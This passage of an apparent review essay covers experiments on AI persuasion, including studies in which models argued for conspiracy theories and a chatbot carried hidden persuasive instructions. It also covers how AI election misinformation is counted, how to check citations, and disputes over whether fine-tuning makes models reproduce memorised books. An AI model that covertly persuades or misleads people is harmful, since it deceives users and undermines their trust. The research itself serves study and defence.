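GPT-3 was nearly as persuasive as the propagandists, and a little human help removed most of the remaining gap. The paper also reports 52.7% agreement for the best of three articles per topic from the improved prompt, which is higher than for the original propaganda. That figure probably overstates how much new readers would agree, because the researchers picked the best articles by how much respondents agreed after reading them, and some of those articles scored well by chance.

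The human benchmark was not very demanding either, since the originals contained typing and grammatical errors and only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy. Several of the claims were debatable rather than false, so the 19-point increase from GPT-3's articles does not measure how many people came to believe something untrue. Participants read the articles and answered in the same survey, so the result does not show how long the effect lasted.

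The experiment used a model that is now very old, and Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to do at least as well. A propagandist may gain more from quantity than from quality. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a real state-backed website, found evidence that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of topics.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

A conversation persuades people more than an article does. This is one result of the largest set of experiments on the subject, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in *Science*. They recruited 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. (The discussion section counts 17 models, so citations may give either number.) The procedure was:

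1. The participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100.
2. They discussed it with a model that had instructions to win them over. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.
3. They rated the statement again.
4. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points. A conversation with GPT-4.5 had a 52% larger effect than a 200-word message by the same model. The statements were opinions about policy, so people who changed their minds did not necessarily come to believe anything false.

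The experiments varied several features that might make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| For open-weight models, a second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
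| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The last row is surprising because much of the public worry is about messages tailored to each person. The number of checkable claims in a conversation mattered more than tailoring. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the experimental conditions.

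A 2026 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues supported this explanation. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

### Why the more persuasive answers were less accurate

The 2025 experiments also used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions designed for maximum persuasion, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

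The methods that made these models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, but the evidence suggests that the inaccurate claims did not cause the increase in persuasion. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. They also told one model to fabricate information, and its persuasiveness did not increase, though this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The inaccuracies were probably a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

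### How long the effects last, and whether people act on them

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. An AI conversation can therefore have a lasting effect, but a measurement taken right afterwards greatly overstates it.

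Opinions also predict behaviour imperfectly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Supplying facts on the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but raised signing the least. Most of the increase in signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

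The paper describes the effects on attitudes and on behaviour as uncorrelated, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions, and with so few conditions the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. Signing a petition also requires little commitment, so the result may not extend to decisions such as whether to vaccinate a child.

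### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Language models' persuasive ability can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction had not faded after two months.

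Later experiments support the finding. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations over nine trials. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate Dutch and German team, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI.

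Costello and colleagues tested whether the method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
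| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only truthful arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote a theory, it usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

GPT-4o was not reliably more persuasive when it argued against the theory than when it argued for it, but a simple instruction to be truthful made it so. This was partly because GPT-4o then failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations. The instruction didn't remove the problem, because a model can mislead with true statements by leaving out context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

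People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that proportion by less than 9 points with every model. These are stated intentions, since nobody posted anything.

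The paper's abstract reports that people trusted AI more after a model had argued for a conspiracy theory than after it had argued against one, but the evidence is mixed. The first experiment found a small difference in that direction, while an analysis pooling all four experiments found higher trust after arguments against the theory.

The participants were all undecided, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot can convert a firm sceptic. The experiments also had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation, so the researchers relied on earlier studies in which belief hardly changed in such groups.

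### What survey experiments leave out

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to read a particular article or talk to a particular chatbot. Outside an experiment, people choose their sources, can stop reading, and encounter opposing views. Each of these differences can change the result.

The choice of source matters because people discount sources they distrust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. In ordinary life, people who suspect a chatbot of bias can avoid it, but survey participants have to talk to it to complete the task.

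A persuasive effect measured before anyone has rebutted the false claims can be temporary. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points and ended below its starting level. This was an unusually favourable test of correction, because the correction came immediately and with the researchers' authority. In ordinary life, a correction may arrive weeks later or never reach the person.

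Attention is probably the largest difference. A rough estimate of the effect on a population is

average change = share of people who have the conversation × average change per conversation

If one adult in 20 had a conversation like those in the 2026 study, average opinion would move by about 0.65 points at first (0.05 × 12.9) and by about 0.1 points several months later (0.05 × 1.9). The one-in-20 share is hypothetical, and a survey experiment cannot measure the real share because it sets the share at 100%.

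Velez and colleagues tried to measure what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted the conversation. The others used the ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group also had one openly persuasive conversation, as in a typical survey experiment.

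Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for one proposal changed by about 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion, which could easily be chance, and by about 21 points after the open conversation.

The main obstacle was that the topic seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants with the hidden instructions never encountered it, even though participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and new features encouraged discussion of the economy. The estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity was not the only obstacle. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on the topic compared with 212 in the open conversation.

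Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some participants had last seen a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14. This comparison is only suggestive because it depends on what participants chose to discuss.

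Survey experiments can also understate the risk, since they usually test one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, while a chatbot in regular use may know its user well and have many chances to persuade. The field experiment included some of that familiarity and repetition and still found a small effect. However, its chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and it tested arguments about a policy, not false claims. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would risk losing users, since participants rated even the restrained chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

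## Estimating how much AI misinformation circulates and what it changes

A persuasive falsehood has little effect on a country if hardly anyone sees it, so a model's ability to write one doesn't show its impact. A rough estimate of the impact is

people with a lasting change of view = population × share exposed × share of those who change their view × share of changes that last

Here is an example with invented numbers. In a population of one million, 2% see an AI-written falsehood, which is 20,000 people. Of these, 5% (1,000) change their view, and a third of the changes last, which leaves about 333 people. If all 333 switched their vote from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 666 votes, or about 0.07 percentage points.

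The uncertainties in the three shares also multiply. If each share could be anywhere from a third to three times its assumed value, the result could range from about 12 to 9,000 people.

Persuasion experiments like those described earlier can provide the last two shares. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two others, with 1,223 participants, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning and debunking reduced that influence.

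The share of people exposed has to come from counts of what circulates. The formula also assumes that these people would react like the participants in an experiment, though many of those who see a falsehood may already believe it. Finally, it estimates the effect of the falsehood rather than the effect of using AI to write it. If a propagandist would otherwise have paid someone to write the same story, using AI saved money but had no additional effect on what people believe.

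### Lists of deepfakes and fact-checkers' records

A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that shows people doing or saying things they didn't. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, analysed all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some were parodies, and in 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, the apparent aim was better campaign material. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 cases of political deception. (The essay first stated that most of the uses were not deceptive, and the authors later corrected this to half, so citations may repeat the older wording.)

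Such a list contains only what journalists noticed, recognised as AI and thought worth reporting. It would miss a fake that fooled everyone, or one that stayed in private chat groups. It can also include items by mistake, as WIRED's did with a video that used a hired actor. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many entries may be missing, but note that a list by the German Marshall Fund, which started earlier, had only 133 entries.

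Neither total measures audience size, since each counts a fake once whether ten people or ten million saw it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) comes closer to measuring exposure. Its 112 AI-made or AI-altered items, from January 2025 to March 2026, had tens of millions of views in total. But one person can account for many views, and a view doesn't show that the person believed the item.

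In the News Literacy Project's fact-checking records of the 2024 US election, "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing, actors or old footage, were seven times as common as AI-made content. In fact-checkers' records from Bangladesh, they were over 20 times as common as deepfakes. However, fact-checkers choose which claims to check, so these ratios describe their caseload, not what the public saw. The ratios are also from 2024, and AI tools have become better and cheaper since.

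### Samples from platforms and campaigns

Researchers can run an AI detector on a large sample of posts instead of relying on what journalists notice. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) did this for posts on X about the 2024 US election and estimated that 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts were AI-generated. About 10% of the users who spread AI images accounted for 80% of those images.

The 12% is the share of images flagged as AI-generated, which are not necessarily false. It may also overstate the share that were AI-generated. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) report in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* that the image detector had a false-positive rate of 6.5% and a false-negative rate of 1.6%. If the 6.5% is the share of real images that the detector wrongly flagged, the true share of AI images was about 6%, since (0.12 − 0.065) / (1 − 0.016 − 0.065) ≈ 0.06. If the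 6.5% is the share of flagged images that were real, the 12% is nearly right.

Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. Their detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-made, and AI use increased over the period. They tested the image detector on 340 images, half of them AI-made. It agreed with the existing labels for 78.3% of the images, missed AI in 16.5% and wrongly flagged 5.2%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all 340 images, and the detector must have wrongly flagged about 10% of the real ones. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images in total, so it evidently made false alarms less often on them than in the test. How much less often is unknown, so the true share of AI images could be well below 6.1%. It could also be higher, because the detector missed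 about a third of the AI images in the test.

Campaigns' own statements and spending records give an incomplete picture of their AI use. The researchers checked 505 X posts with images that the detector had flagged and found no disclosure of AI use. Spending records omit free tools because campaigns have no expense to report.

### Advertisements, news sites and influence operations

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertising, counts ads made or enhanced with AI, which its staff identify through disclaimers, news reports and visual signs. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on known AI ads at $19.7 million by late May, roughly 1% of spending in congressional and gubernatorial races. By early September, the project had counted 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026).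 Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives the project's October count as 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a total more than 3,000 times that of 2024.

An increase of that size is surely real, but the exact multiple is unreliable. In May 2026 the project described its AI count as a new line of analysis, so it probably found a larger share of the AI ads in 2026 than anyone had in 2024. It also calls its figures undercounts, because many AI ads carry no label. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos are unlabelled. The totals also don't show how many of the ads were misleading.

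Counts of AI-written news sites, such as NewsGuard's, measure supply. One operator can set up hundreds of sites that hardly anyone reads, and some of their articles may be accurate. Identifying the sites is also slow. The Philadelphia outlet Billy Penn, quoted by Deck, followed several local news sites for months because it suspected that AI was running them. On one site, the author pages of at least three journalists listed stories they hadn't written.

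AI companies can see evidence of propaganda that outsiders can't, because propagandists leave traces in the accounts they use. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an OpenAI report from October 2026 on Iranian operatives who tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven invented reporters in small and medium-sized outlets. A researcher at Clemson University said that legitimate outlets had published some of the material. But a company sees only the use of its own models, detects only part of the abuse, and decides what to publish. Operations that run an open-weight model on their own computers never appear in such reports. An increase in reported operations could therefore reflect more propaganda, better detection or more openness.

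### The argument that demand is the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. Their main argument concerns the share of people exposed:

1. More supply raises consumption only if misinformation is scarce or if people want more of it than they can find.
2. It is not scarce. Falsehoods are free and plentiful online, and many go unnoticed.
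3. People who want it can already find it. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation, and a small, very active group consumes most of it. That group stands out for low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not for better access.
4. Attention is limited, so additional falsehoods mostly compete with existing ones for the same audience.

Simon and colleagues add that better fakes would change little, because propagandists have had Photoshop for decades and most people would rarely see them. AI can also help journalists. People consume so much more reliable news than misinformation that, according to an estimate they cite, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. This estimate is less convincing than the rest of the argument because it assumes that an accurate article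 can offset a false one, but a good article about taxes doesn't help someone who has read the wrong polling date.

On personalised falsehoods, they argue that the main cost is reaching people and that tailored political messages have small effects. Simon and Altay later applied the same reasoning to elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

Kapoor and Narayanan provide some evidence for this view. They estimated that each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI. The finding covers only fakes that journalists listed individually, so it doesn't apply to uses that only AI makes affordable, such as a million separate conversations with voters.

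The argument is strong for posts and websites that people must seek out or choose to share. Most of its evidence is from before chatbots were common, and Simon and colleagues note that it comes mainly from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets. They leave out the possibility that chatbots might build relationships with people and then misinform them, which they considered entirely speculative in 2023. They also leave out the possibility that chatbots might mislead people by mistake.

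### Replies to the argument

**Chatbots as a direct source.** A person who asks a chatbot when to vote and gets the wrong date has been misinformed without seeking misinformation. Exposure then depends on how many people ask and how often the answer is wrong. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information on the 2026 election. Bode and Groome also report an audit in which answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate about 92–95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish.

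If each of those adults asked one such question, about 0.4–0.6% of all adults would have received a wrong answer (0.08 × 0.05 to 0.08 × 0.08). This is a rough guess, since many people asked about other things or asked several questions, and nobody knows how many relied on the answers. The 8% may also understate exposure, because search engines show AI summaries to people who never open a chatbot. Xinhua reports a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about two in five voters had received election details from such a summary.

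These errors don't all favour one side. The evidence on deliberate falsehoods is more reassuring. Ahmed, who worked on tests of popular chatbots between February and August 2026, reports that the chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, though most could not recognise AI-made images, even their own.

**Targeting and distribution.** Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports a forecast that data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help aim future ads at very specific audiences. In the experiments described earlier, tailoring a message to its reader made it only a little more persuasive. Better targeting could still matter by changing who sees an ad, since an ad can persuade more people among 20,000 undecided voters than among 20,000 committed ones. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, told Xinhua that propagandists can keep varying a post until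 some versions get past content moderation. That would make distribution easier, which Simon and colleagues treat as the main obstacle, but she gave no measurements.

Paid advertising is a partial exception to the demand argument, because viewers don't choose the ads they see. But the $187 million was spent on showing AI ads to people, which illustrates that reaching an audience is still expensive even when ads are cheap to make. Simon and colleagues would also argue that political ads have small effects whoever makes them.

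**Harm to trust.** AI fakes could do harm without convincing anyone of a specific falsehood. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt what is real. Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing genuine recordings as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Simon and colleagues argue, however, that politicians did this before generative AI, and that exaggerated warnings about AI can themselves reduce trust in accurate news. The formula above leaves out this harm because it counts changes of view on one claim. Measuring it would require tracking trust over time and separating AI's effect from the many other reasons people distrust the media.

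All the counts of AI misinformation have large gaps, so a low count is weak evidence that little is circulating. For the same reason, critics cannot show that a lot is circulating. In countries with few fact-checkers, both sides have very little evidence.

### The elections of 2024

The best-known AI fake of the 2024 US election was a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the audio took 20 minutes and $1 to make, and the case stood out partly because nobody repeated it. PolitiFact also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said that AI did not drive two of the major false stories before election day, the claims that immigrants were eating pets and the falsehoods about hurricane relief.

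Both cases fit the demand argument. Convincing fakes cost almost nothing to make, yet they did not appear in large numbers, and two of the most successful falsehoods didn't need AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that AI misinformation had much less impact than people had feared in every country that had voted by then. That is a fair reading of the visible evidence, but it rests on the absence of known cases rather than measurements of what voters believed. One researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties, an effect that a search for false beliefs or changed votes could easily miss.

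### The US midterms of November 2026

The midterms were a harder test because campaigns used far more AI. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, identifies James Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates, and he won the Texas Senate race. Earlier in the campaign, Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, reported that a conservative group's AI-generated ads skewed his words and positions. Nationally, Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI ads in Deck's total, and Republicans suffered heavy losses.

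These results make it unlikely that AI ads had a large, decisive effect in favour of the party that used them most, but they can't show that the ads had no effect. Without the ads, Talarico might have won by more and the Republicans might have lost more seats. Campaigns may also use their most aggressive ads in races they expect to lose, which would make the ads look useless even if they worked.

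CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) has a cautious headline. Experts told the broadcaster that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and less trust. A month after the election, no study with a comparison group seems to have measured how AI ads affected the vote.

### When a study could have found an effect

"No effect was found" is informative only if the study was large enough to find an effect that matters. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

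n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of people who hold the view and d is the true difference between the groups. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies the formula to the invented example, assuming that about half of the population holds the view.

| Groups compared | True difference | People needed in each group |
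|---|---|---|
| People who have just seen the falsehood, and people who haven't | 5 points | about 1,600 |
| The same groups after the temporary changes have faded | 1.7 points | about 14,000 |
| A population in which the falsehood circulates, and one in which it doesn't | 0.033 points | about 35 million |

An ordinary survey with 1,000 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. It would have only about a 60% chance of detecting even the immediate effect in this example, and no realistic chance of detecting the effect on the whole population. Complete election results wouldn't reveal that effect either, because elections differ by far more than 0.033 points for many reasons besides AI.

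A confidence interval shows which effects a study has ruled out. Gueorguieva and colleagues provide a useful example, although it concerns the effect of state laws on campaigns' use of AI, not persuasion. They compared candidates who were subject to a law on AI in elections with candidates who weren't:

| Candidates | Estimated effect on amount of AI content (transformed scale) | 95% confidence interval |
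|---|---|---|
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |

The study's summary reports that federal candidates use less AI content under such laws, with "no effect on state or municipal races". But the intervals for state and municipal candidates both include −0.035, the estimate for federal candidates, so the study cannot rule out that the laws had the same effect in all three kinds of race. The municipal sample had only 144 candidates.

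A study of AI ads could avoid this problem by deciding the smallest effect that would matter, then recruiting enough people to detect it. Researchers could randomly assign households to see an AI-made ad, a conventional ad with the same message, or neither. The difference between the first two groups would show what AI adds, and a later survey would show how much of that difference lasts. To estimate the effect of a real campaign, they would also need audience data from broadcasters and platforms.

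## Checking whether a cited paper supports the claim

A sound paper can still be cited for a claim it doesn't support. Tamas and Kamminga (2026), in *Adding a simple log to in-text citations to strengthen information literacy*, describe a citation as four promises: the source exists, it supports the claim, its finding is valid, and the finding applies in the new context. Their example of a broken promise involves a 2010 commentary in which Stang argues against using the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a checklist for judging the quality of studies. By June 2025 the commentary had about 14,500 citations, and thousands of articles had cited it to justify using the scale. Its title can be mistaken for that of a neutral introduction, which probably misled people who read only the title.

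### Six questions to ask in order

For claims about leaks and falsehoods, six more specific questions cover the same ground:

1. Does the work exist? Search for articles in Crossref or OpenAlex and for books in WorldCat, since language models sometimes invent references. If the work is a preprint, note the version, because numbers and wording can change.
2. Does it report the finding itself? Reviews and introductions repeat other people's results. If the supporting sentence has a reference of its own, go to that work and start again.
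3. Which model and data did the researchers test, and when? An open-weight model, a fine-tuned model and a deployed chatbot can behave very differently, even if they come from the same developer.
4. What did they count, and as a share of what? Write the figure out in full, such as "16.9% of the outputs obtained by an attack", and see whether the claim still sounds right.
5. Was there a control? For memorisation, this means a matched comparison with text the model never saw. For persuasion, it means a group that didn't receive the message.
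6. At which level is the finding, and at which is the claim? The four levels are those set out at the start: under test, in ordinary use, at scale, and harm. A finding at one level is weak support for a claim at another.

The first two questions often take only minutes to answer, and a citation that fails either one needs no further checking. The others require reading the methods section, so they are worth the time mainly for claims that an argument depends on.

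Keeping a record helps. Tamas and Kamminga had 120 students, in 32 groups, submit a spreadsheet with three columns: the sentence that makes the claim, the source file, and the sentence in the source that supports it. Every group managed this, although many got the file formats wrong. A checker who can't find a supporting sentence should report how they searched, because the evidence may be in a figure or table they overlooked.

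### What *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* measured

A current dispute turns mainly on the fourth and fifth questions. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. (The lead author is not the Liu who led the 2025 study of text completion.) The paper first appeared in March 2026. It covers GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, and 81 books by 47 contemporary authors. The procedure was:

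1. Divide each book into excerpts of 300–500 words. Have GPT-4o summarise each excerpt in about half as many words, in the order of the original sentences.
2. Fine-tune a model on some of the books, so that it learns to turn a summary into the full excerpt.
3. Give the model the summaries of a different book, and collect 100 outputs for each.
4. Mark every run of five or more words that an output shares with any part of that book.
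5. Remove any stretch of five or more words that also occurs in the summary.
6. Divide the number of words marked at least once by the length of the book.

The 85–90% figure is the maximum coverage of a book. Average coverage was about 35% when the researchers fine-tuned a model on other books by the same author, and about 49% when they fine-tuned it on Haruki Murakami's books and tested it on other authors' books. Citing the 85–90% figure without "up to" therefore makes the typical result look about twice as large as it was.

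Even 90% coverage doesn't mean anyone obtained a readable copy of the book, because the matching words are scattered over many outputs, mixed with other text and possibly out of order. The researchers needed the book itself to write the prompts and find the matches.

### Cooper's objections

Cooper published a detailed criticism of the paper in September 2026, after people involved in or considering copyright suits had asked him about it. He has co-authored rival methods of measuring extraction, including the one by Ahmed and colleagues, so he isn't neutral. But anyone can check his objections against the paper and its published code.

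He objects first to the five-word minimum, which is far below the usual one of about 37 words. Adding up many short matches that could be coincidences does not make them better evidence. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports coverage of 20–51% although no single output contained a matching passage of more than 20 words. (That count compares each output only with the excerpt its prompt described, so longer matches with other parts of the book are possible.)

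The prompts may also give away some of the wording. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh. A model could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of the book without having memorised any of them. Step 5 wouldn't remove the match, because the summary doesn't contain five of those words in a row. The risk seems greatest for GPT-4o because, according to Cooper, the released code instructed it to use every sentence of the summary in order, which the paper doesn't mention.

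A matched comparison, with books published after the models were trained, would have measured both problems, but Cooper found none in the paper.

The paper also doesn't report what the experiments cost. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book, even with a bulk discount. Buying the books would be much cheaper, and the outputs don't keep the words in the right order. This weakens Liu and colleagues' suggestion that such outputs could substitute for the originals and leave people little reason to respect a paywall.

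### What the authors' controls can and cannot rule out

The paper includes several controls. The Murakami experiment makes it unlikely that the models were just imitating the style of the author they were tested on. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage when given the same kind of summary was only 7.36%, and its longest match was 26 words.

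Another control used invented stories for the fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues report in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML that this yielded "near-zero extraction". But Cooper points out that it raised GPT-4o's coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, while the longest match in a single output stayed at 18 words. Training a model to expand summaries can apparently triple the coverage without producing longer copied passages. Liu and colleagues can't reasonably treat 19.4% as almost nothing here and as a fifth of a book in the main results.

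They do not seem to have published a direct reply to Cooper. The November 2026 version of the paper doesn't cite his criticism, but it contains three analyses relevant to it.

The first control estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Liu and colleagues compared 30 books with outputs that the models had written from summaries of unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11.1%. When they compared two unrelated books directly, coverage was only 0.9%. The difference probably comes largely from the much greater amount of generated text. The main averages of 35% and 49% are well above 11.1%, so chance alone doesn't explain them. But the summaries in this control described a different book, so they couldn't leak the wording of the one being scored. A test on unseen books, using outputs written from summaries of those same books, might well give a higher false-positive rate.

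The second analysis examines leaks from the summaries. On average, a summary contained 57% of the proper nouns in its excerpt and 20% of the content words. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, these shares had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match. This is good evidence that leaks don't explain the long matches, though Cooper never suggested they did. It is weak evidence about short matches, because the analysis used only the longest match for each excerpt.

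The third gives the match lengths that Cooper had found missing. Matches of five to nine words, the kind Cooper considers unreliable, account for 76.6% of the covered words in the experiments across authors and 89.8% in those within one author's work.

The long passages are much better evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote more than 400 consecutive words from Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, and the longest match in any single output was about 460 words. Cooper accepts these passages as real and agrees that a model could not have pieced together text of that length from a summary. The paper therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning can make commercial models reproduce long passages they had memorised earlier. The models may also have memorised 85–90% of a book, as Llama 3.1 70B did with the first Harry Potter novel, but this measure can't show it.

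The evidence on pirated books also needs careful citing. About 90% of the matching passages longer than 150 words do not appear verbatim in two large collections of web text. The authors treat this as circumstantial evidence that the models trained on complete pirated books. But the share fell to about 13% when they ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation.

### When lawyers cite privacy research

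Lawyers have misused sound research on extracting training data from language models. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) responds to court filings from both sides of copyright disputes that cite studies he worked on, and gives three reasons why those studies are poor evidence about copyright. The researchers looked for personal details, while copyright protects creative expression. They used attacks designed to reveal the worst case, not typical behaviour. And they reported lower bounds, because a few hundred verified examples were enough to show that leaks were possible. In his view, lawyers can conclude from these papers only that models sometimes output their training data.

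One filing used the wrong denominator when it argued that extraction had largely failed because only 109 of 175 million generated images were duplicates or near-duplicates of training images. The researchers had selected 350,000 training images and generated 500 images for each, so the rate should be 109 in 350,000, or 0.03%, rather than 0.00006%. Carlini warns against treating even that as a rate of copyright infringement, since researchers looking for copied art might have designed the experiment differently and found more.

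In a suit over the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, the plaintiffs cited the 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues as evidence that verbatim copying of their code was becoming more likely. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more than smaller ones trained the same way. But developers may find ways to make smaller models equally useful, and the researchers tested models without the further training that products receive.

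The study, which did not concern the plaintiffs' code, did not persuade the court. Carlini approves of the ruling, but the ruling seems to contain its own citation error. The court quotes the study as concluding that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations", but Carlini writes that his team did not measure this. The quoted sentence presumably reports someone else's result, and asking the second question in the list above would have revealed this.

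Carlini advises lawyers to collect their own evidence or find research that addresses the legal question directly. The same advice applies to privacy claims. A hospital that wants to know whether its chatbot leaks patient notes should test that chatbot, because a result for GPT-2 can't establish whether the hospital's chatbot leaks them.

### How extraction evidence figured in three cases

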